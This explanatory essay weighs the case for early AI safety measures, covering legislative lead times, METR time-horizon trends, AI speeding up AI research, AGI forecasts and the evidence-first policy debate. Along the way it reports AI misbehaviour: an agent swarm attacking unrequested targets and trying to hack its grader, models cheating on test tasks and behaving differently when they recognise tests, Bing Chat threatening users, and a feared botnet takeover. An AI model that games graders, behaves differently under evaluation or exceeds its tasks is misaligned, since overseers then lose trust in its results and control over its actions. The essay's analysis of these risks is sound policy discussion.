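# Putting AI safety measures in place before more capable systems arrive, and what it would take to show that future AI is safe

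## The argument for acting early, and the terms it uses

Proponents of early AI safety measures argue that protections against serious harm from artificial intelligence should be working before the systems that make them necessary exist. A safety measure is anything people do to make such harm less likely or less severe. It can be a technical safeguard in a model, a company procedure, a law, or a public defence such as a power grid that can withstand a cyberattack. Many researchers, some governments and the heads of several AI companies hold a version of this view. Others answer that nobody can design protection against a machine that doesn't exist yet, that slowing AI down means giving up its benefits, or that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming today.

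Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write prose, produce software and answer questions in chemistry, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of connected units, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the model's weights) to reduce its mistakes. Because developers don't program the model's abilities directly, they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do, and new abilities sometimes surprise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of organisations at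 the frontier small.

The models that count as "frontier" also change over time. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union defined the term by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. In March 2023 it meant OpenAI's GPT-4, which today's leading systems far surpass.

### Three kinds of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use, or misuse, covers harm that somebody intends. A common example is a fraudster using a model to write convincing scam messages. In an extreme case, someone might learn from a model how to make a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this.

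Malfunction covers harm that nobody intends, such as a model giving a patient invented medical advice. Its gravest form is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this. An incident in 2026 made the possibility less remote. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and calls it the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He says a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei infers that a more capable swarm with similar inclinations could have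 done catastrophic damage. That is an extrapolation, though he adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Systemic risk is harm to society as a whole from the widespread use of AI, even where each system does what its users want. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

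Each of the three kinds includes both present harms and future risks. Present harms are damage that is already occurring and documented, such as scams. Future risks are possible damage from systems or uses that do not yet exist, such as a takeover of the internet by rogue agents, and their probability is uncertain. The argument for acting early is about future risks, and mostly about misuse and loss of control.

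### The argument as numbered premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out in full. In order, it runs:

1. Some harms from AI cannot be undone.
2. Safety measures take time to build.
3. Nobody can reliably date the arrival of dangerous capabilities.
4. Some measures that people can start now will still be useful when those capabilities arrive.
5. So those measures should start now.

Irreversibility matters because societies usually let a technology spread and correct it afterwards. Regulators began to clean up car exhausts only when millions of dirty cars were already on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on some forty years of managing such dangers, counts this approach as a success only where nature is resilient enough not to collapse suddenly before the correction comes. With AI, later correction fails in at least one clear case. A developer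 that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on the developer's own computers. Human extinction is the most extreme case of irreversible harm. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argues that an outcome of that size deserves special attention even while experts disagree about its probability. His argument leaves open how much cost and delay to accept to avoid a permanent harm that may never come.

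A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to adopt it until it works. The decision therefore has to come at least that long before the measure is needed. Bengio puts the lead time for legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties at many years, if not decades. A company can change its own procedures much faster, so the argument for starting early is stronger for some measures than for others.

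Nobody knows when a given dangerous capability will arrive. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers did not expect such abilities for decades. A dangerous capability can also arrive unnoticed, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may not show it when tested. But a capability that could come next year could also take twenty years, and a measure built for it might go unused or become outdated. Acting early therefore means deciding when to begin and how much evidence to require first. Researchers and officials openly disagree about how much evidence is needed.

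People who take the dangers seriously disagree most about whether early measures will still be useful when more capable systems arrive. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, took the opposite view in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called it "not too early to put guardrails in place" and to set up institutions. The two positions are partly compatible, because an institution can outlast the models that prompted it, while researchers may learn nothing about later models from an experiment on an obsolete one. Whether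 acting early is useful therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of safety work and for each measure that developers and governments can put in place now.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless the benefits of the measures also outweigh their drawbacks. These drawbacks include the benefits the measures delay and any present harms neglected because people and money were diverted to them. Deciding how to divide attention between the present and the future tests this unstated premise. Someone must also be able to tell whether a measure works. That depends on what a claim that a future system is safe would have to state, and on how far tests, monitoring and proofs can support that claim.

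### Collingridge's dilemma

The conflict between acting early and waiting to know more is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, control has become costly and slow. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, quotes the best-known wording, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

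Late control is hard for reasons other than the number of users. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the obstacles Collingridge identified. Competition narrows the range of options and weakens criticism, because rivals concentrate on doing the same thing better. Experts with a stake in the technology defend it. Large, capital-intensive systems that depend on specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct; Collingridge's cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI shares several of these features. Bengio and colleagues report announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and the companies making them are racing each other.

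Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose options they can correct rather than rely on better forecasting. He told them to keep several alternatives open, prefer low fixed costs where the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, and avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Applied to AI, this advice favours cheap, adjustable safety measures over large, permanent ones, but it also counts against developing AI in large jumps. Genus and Stirling fault him for not saying who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain real influence over it.

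Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation, where knowledge was incomplete but control was strong. Engineers built in several layers of protection, a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle. The problem was more purely one of ignorance when biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. They observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. The article concedes that the outcome could also have been luck.

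The same article lists AI among the hard cases, because the term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" may apply to the wrong ones or miss those it should cover. This is less of a problem for frontier models, because only a handful of organisations train them. That makes frontier training more like aviation or laboratory research than like AI as a whole. However, two of the conditions that helped in other fields are weak here. Private companies pay for most of the work, so public funders cannot set its terms as they could in biology, and a company that holds back may fall behind competitors that do not.

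### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers deciding when to act on AI risks face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective interventions or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The evidence is robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

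Collingridge worried that a technology would become too embedded to change. This account adds that a safety measure can become embedded too. Suppose a legislature requires every developer to pass a particular test before release. Companies hire staff to run it, auditors sell certificates, and officials come to treat a pass as proof of safety. If models then learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, developers must still pass it even though it no longer measures safety, and the people whose work depends on it have reason to defend it. A useless measure can be worse than none if it leads everybody to believe the problem is under control.

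This narrows the case for starting early but does not refute it. Collingridge's advice applies to safety measures as well as to technologies. The measures worth starting early on thin evidence are those whose failure people would notice and could easily repair. A measure that would be hard to withdraw needs stronger evidence.

### From the pause letter to the calls for pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and argued that nobody should build powerful systems without first having good reason to expect them to be beneficial. Two months later Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November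 the governments at Bletchley, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Official support had weakened by February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The US vice president told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as reported in Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Pressure returned from inside the industry in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By September, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed it. On 12 September Amodei called for slower gains in capability, and Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed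 him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, warned that rivals abroad would catch up, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The later proposals are less demanding than the 2023 letter. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety measures can keep up. Amodei changed his mind because of the swarm incident and recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. He sees this as the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Some people, including ABC News, reserve the term for systems that improve themselves independently, which would be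 a further step.

Bengio explains that the process could speed up once developers have trained a single model that matches the best human AI researchers, because they can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, without rest. This larger research workforce builds a better model, which does the next round of research. Shortages of data or energy could slow the loop, and Bengio and colleagues count such bottlenecks among the reasons why progress might level off instead. If the loop does run fast, it would produce a capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is large relative to the time needed to respond. For illustration, if a law takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, and a jump takes six months, the law will be ready in time only if somebody began work on it long before the jump was in sight.

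## How long measures take to build, and how soon they may be needed

Whether a safety measure will be ready in time depends on its lead time and on when the capability it guards against arrives. Past laws and security projects give a rough idea of the lead time, because there are records of when they began and when they took effect. The capability's arrival can only be forecast, and AI researchers' forecasts differ by decades.

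### Lead times on record

The time it takes to put a law in place should be counted from the first proposal to the date companies have to comply. The count should include the time before the law passes because its supporters can't enact it on their own, and the time after because companies often don't have to comply until long after it is signed.

| Measure | Count starts | Takes effect | Elapsed time |
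|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 (proposal) | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 4 years 3 months; 5 years 3 months to enforcement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 (proposal) | December 2027, moved from August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 (proposal) | August 2028, moved from August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |
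| California's SB 53 | January 2025 (introduction) | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 (introduction) | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois's SB 315, audit duty | July 2026 (signature) | 2028 | About 1 year 6 months from signature alone |
| Securing model weights against the most capable states | May 2024 (RAND's recommendations) | No date | Years (estimate) |

The Illinois dates come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The last row comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They judged that no company could yet withstand a top-priority theft attempt by the most capable states, and that doing so would take years of investment and help from national security agencies. This technical work may take longer than a state law does.

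California looks fastest partly because its count starts with SB 53 and leaves out SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took one year and eleven months, about as long as New York. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months, so a date in a statute is best read as the earliest on which a measure might work. Even then, a duty may take a while to have any effect. An auditor who starts in 2028, for example, has to finish the audit before anyone can act on it.

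### How fast the models are improving

The best-known yardstick for the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI agents work on their own. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

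p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These figures measure task difficulty by the time a human expert needs, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

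METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). If that rate held for 18 months, the horizon would double five times and reach 32 working weeks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the long-run rate much lower, at one doubling in about 210 days, which would multiply the horizon by six over 18 months.

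The figures for the strongest models are rough. Before the November update, METR's suite had 228 tasks, and only five took people 16 hours or longer. METR therefore called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The new suite has far longer tasks, but for most of them METR estimated how long people would need instead of timing them.

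Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. With its first set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time since 2023 of about 165 days. With a larger set and a later correction, the estimate fell to about 129 days.

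Some tenfold increases in a model's time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Some models also cheat on the test tasks. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these a robust measurement.

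A larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained and mostly have answers a computer can check, while most jobs depend on context and on other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, he put the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. However, Naam inferred these higher figures from the models' scores on a general capability index, so he was not comparing two direct measurements of the same models.

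Other tests support him on the main point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

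How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, much like the tasks in METR's suite, and an attacker can try again after failing. But repeated attempts help less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks close to its own horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models still do badly at judgments such as choosing a promising research direction, so an estimate of when AI will automate research should rely more on Naam's and Hong's evidence.

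### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI is already speeding up AI research, forecasts based on past growth will underestimate future progress. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

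The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Growth in that score had reached 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is harder for outsiders to check than the speed-up itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster.

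A doubling in overall progress would mean that AI had increased researchers' effective labour by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from better methods, so progress in methods must speed up by somewhat more than two times, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the estimate is uncertain. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the effective labour. New ideas also get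 harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

METR piloted a direct experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared one model with another on a single task.

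Google has made conflicting statements about how much AI is speeding up its AI research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If research is getting harder, AI may be contributing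 a great deal while only keeping progress at its old pace. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it refers to measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was describing causes.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop any acceleration from continuing. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, which extra researchers cannot replace.

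### Forecasts of arrival

Most published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026). His definition is demanding and requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, uses the term "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. On 25 November 2026, Legg gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

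Researchers as a group have given much later estimates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field's forecasting methods for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers they cite gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question about the same event can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Estimates have moved earlier across all of these methods, which is some evidence for earlier dates, but too few forecasts have been resolved to show how far anyone's probabilities can be trusted.

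These dates are also an imperfect guide to when a measure will be needed, because a model may be able to help with a cyberattack long before it can do most jobs. In September 2026, Amodei worried more specifically that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His company has a stake in how governments respond. But if work on any law in the table had started from scratch that month, the law would not have been ready within 6 months, the early end of his range.

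### The chance of being late

Someone who cannot name an arrival date can still put probabilities on several dates and work out the chance that a measure will be late. Let F(t) be the probability that the capability arrives within t months from now. If work begins after s months and takes L months, then:

P(late) = F(s + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that the capability has a 20% chance of arriving within 12 months, 50% within 24 and 70% within 36, and that the probability rises in a straight line between those points. Suppose also that the measure takes 18 months to build, the time Illinois allowed between signing its law and starting the audits. If work starts today, the measure is ready in month 18, halfway between months 12 and 24, and has a 35% chance of being late. If work starts in a year, it is ready in month 30, halfway between months 24 and 36, and the chance of being late is 60%.

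If progress slows so that each arrival date is twice as far away, the chance of arrival is 20% within 24 months, 50% within 48 and 70% within 72.

| Lead time | Late if work starts today | Late if work starts in a year | Today, slower progress | In a year, slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 35% | 5% | 15% |
| 18 months | 35% | 60% | 15% | 27.5% |
| 30 months | 60% | At least 70% | 27.5% | 42.5% |

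For the 18-month measure, waiting a year adds 25 percentage points to the risk at the original pace and 12.5 at the slower one. Shorter lead times also reduce the risk. A company that can put a measure in place in six months can start a year from now and face the same 35% risk as a legislature that starts an 18-month process today.

Delaying the capability can also allow more time to build safety measures. Amodei argues for pacing, saying that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. In the example, pushing every arrival date back by a year cuts the chance that the 18-month measure is late from 35% to 10%. If the legislature also waits a year, the chance returns to 35%.

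Waiting a year to see whether the capability appears raises the risk that the measure will be late. In the example, there is a 20% chance that the capability appears during that year, in which case the measure is already late. If it does not appear, a measure started then will be late only if the capability arrives in the following 18 months. The probability of that is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 50%, compared with 35% for a measure started now. The risk is higher even after an uneventful year because work on the measure could have been under way during that time.

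This calculation treats a measure a week late the same as one five years late, and it leaves out what the measure costs. It also assumes the measure works once it is finished. A 35% chance of being late may be tolerable if the measure is meant to prevent a minor harm, but far too high if the harm is irreversible.

### Forecasts that turned out wrong

Forecasts of AI capabilities have been both too low and too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January 2026 her median guess for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November update gave the strongest models a horizon of about a working week, close to the 40 hours she had given a 20% chance of exceeding.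 By contrast, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached only about two hours and 17 minutes.

Critics can fairly conclude that nobody should plan around a single date, but waiting is not necessarily safe, because capable systems may arrive earlier than forecast as well as later. Suppose, again for illustration, that planners trust their forecast less and spread the probabilities out to 30% within 12 months, 50% within 24 and 60% within 36, leaving the median unchanged. The measure that takes 18 months to build then has a 40% chance of being late if work starts today and a 55% chance if it starts in a year. The greater uncertainty makes the measure slightly more likely to be late even if work starts today, but it reduces the added risk from waiting a year from 25 percentage points to 15.

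The objection is stronger if forecasts are consistently too early, because planners would then have more time, roughly as in the slower columns of the table. There is reason to suspect this bias, since company leaders can attract investment by predicting rapid progress. But the estimates that Sarma and colleagues reviewed, including those from researchers outside the companies, have mostly had to move earlier. The record is too short to show whether forecasts are biased.

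Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and choosing observable events that would prompt planners to reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. At METR's latest doubling time, the 50% horizon would pass two working weeks around March 2027, at least nine months before the Illinois audits, although METR's tidy tasks are an easier test than a real project.

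## How much evidence to require before acting

Forecasts cannot establish when a dangerous capability will arrive, so a government that wants to be ready has to decide how much evidence of danger to require before acting. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, faced that decision in September 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee the models.

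Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but said its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, so it could miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, while holding large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis, saying in a press release on the California State Senate website that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped to craft it. He added that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

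Both men wanted to act before a disaster. They disagreed about what evidence was enough.

### The case for strong evidence first

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" needs strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. They do not define "highly committal", but they evidently don't mean every rule, because they favour more transparency from developers, suggest a register of capable models, and want an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that already posed by older tools such as search engines. Finally, they propose a blueprint that matches possible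 findings, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability, to policy responses, so that people who disagree about what will happen could still agree on how to respond if it did.

Arvind Narayanan, who signed that statement, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are guesses. A forecaster can sometimes justify a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and their estimates differ greatly. In a months-long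 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.

A good track record would not show which forecaster to believe about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates the probability of every danger less likely than that, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and a trillion under another.

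Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Their scepticism weakens that last claim because, as a reader commented under the essay, if nobody can estimate the danger, we can't be confident that restrictions make it worse.

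### Why the available evidence may mislead

A high standard of proof works well only if the available evidence gives a fair picture of the risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the evidence does not. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, the assistant sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since an opposing lawyer can use an engineer's worried email in court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists unequal access to information among the causes of the evidence dilemma.

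Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. A developer can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group and train it not to, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes.

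Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen goals for process rules, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States and Britain one each. That count predates the US state laws of 2025 and 2026.

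This distinction partly answers Newsom's objection to selecting models by size. Wrongly requiring a developer to register a model does less harm than wrongly banning its deployment, because the developer only has to fill in some unnecessary forms and the public still gets a useful product.

The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both want registers, outside testing and incident reports, and they differ mainly over the order. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues propose research milestones, such as a classification of AI risks, on the way to policy recommendations. Casper and colleagues reply that existing work arguably meets several of these milestones already, so a government could use them as an excuse to delay. They also point out that five of the statement's seventeen signatories, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are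 a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they respond to the complaint that their fifteen goals would burden developers. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding ones. But a voluntary promise is easier to adapt than a legal duty, and smaller developers have made no such promises. The burden also varies by goal, since registering a model takes little more than paperwork, while an outside risk assessment requires scarce experts and access to trade secrets. A process rule can therefore be burdensome, and calling it a process rule does not show how much evidence should be required before adopting it.

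### What earlier technologies suggest

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study of how California should proceed. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It still demands evidence, but it also counts simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The report endorses no particular bill and recommends that governments make companies publish more information, have outsiders verify it, and collect reports of harm.

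Tobacco and fossil fuels are both cases of reacting too late in which companies knew more than they admitted. In the 1950s, strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette manufacturers' own research confirmed the link, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first US regulation, in 1966, required only a warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous". ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Compulsory disclosure and independent checks might have helped in both cases.

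The internet's designers did not act on public warnings about its security. A 1976 article described 339 computer-related crimes and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. As businesses and millions of users came online, the flaws became too deeply embedded to remove. More evidence would have made little difference, because nobody was required to respond to it.

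Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also describe rules that worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and from 1968 the US government required belts in all new cars, over the industry's opposition. Officials estimate that seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful. The comparison with AI is loose, because a seat belt protects the person wearing it from a familiar danger, whereas nobody can opt out of the effects of AI on society.

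The people who raised the alarm about tobacco, fossil fuels and the internet were right. These cases show the harm of ignoring a correct warning, but we can't use them to estimate how often warnings are correct.

### How often past alarms were false

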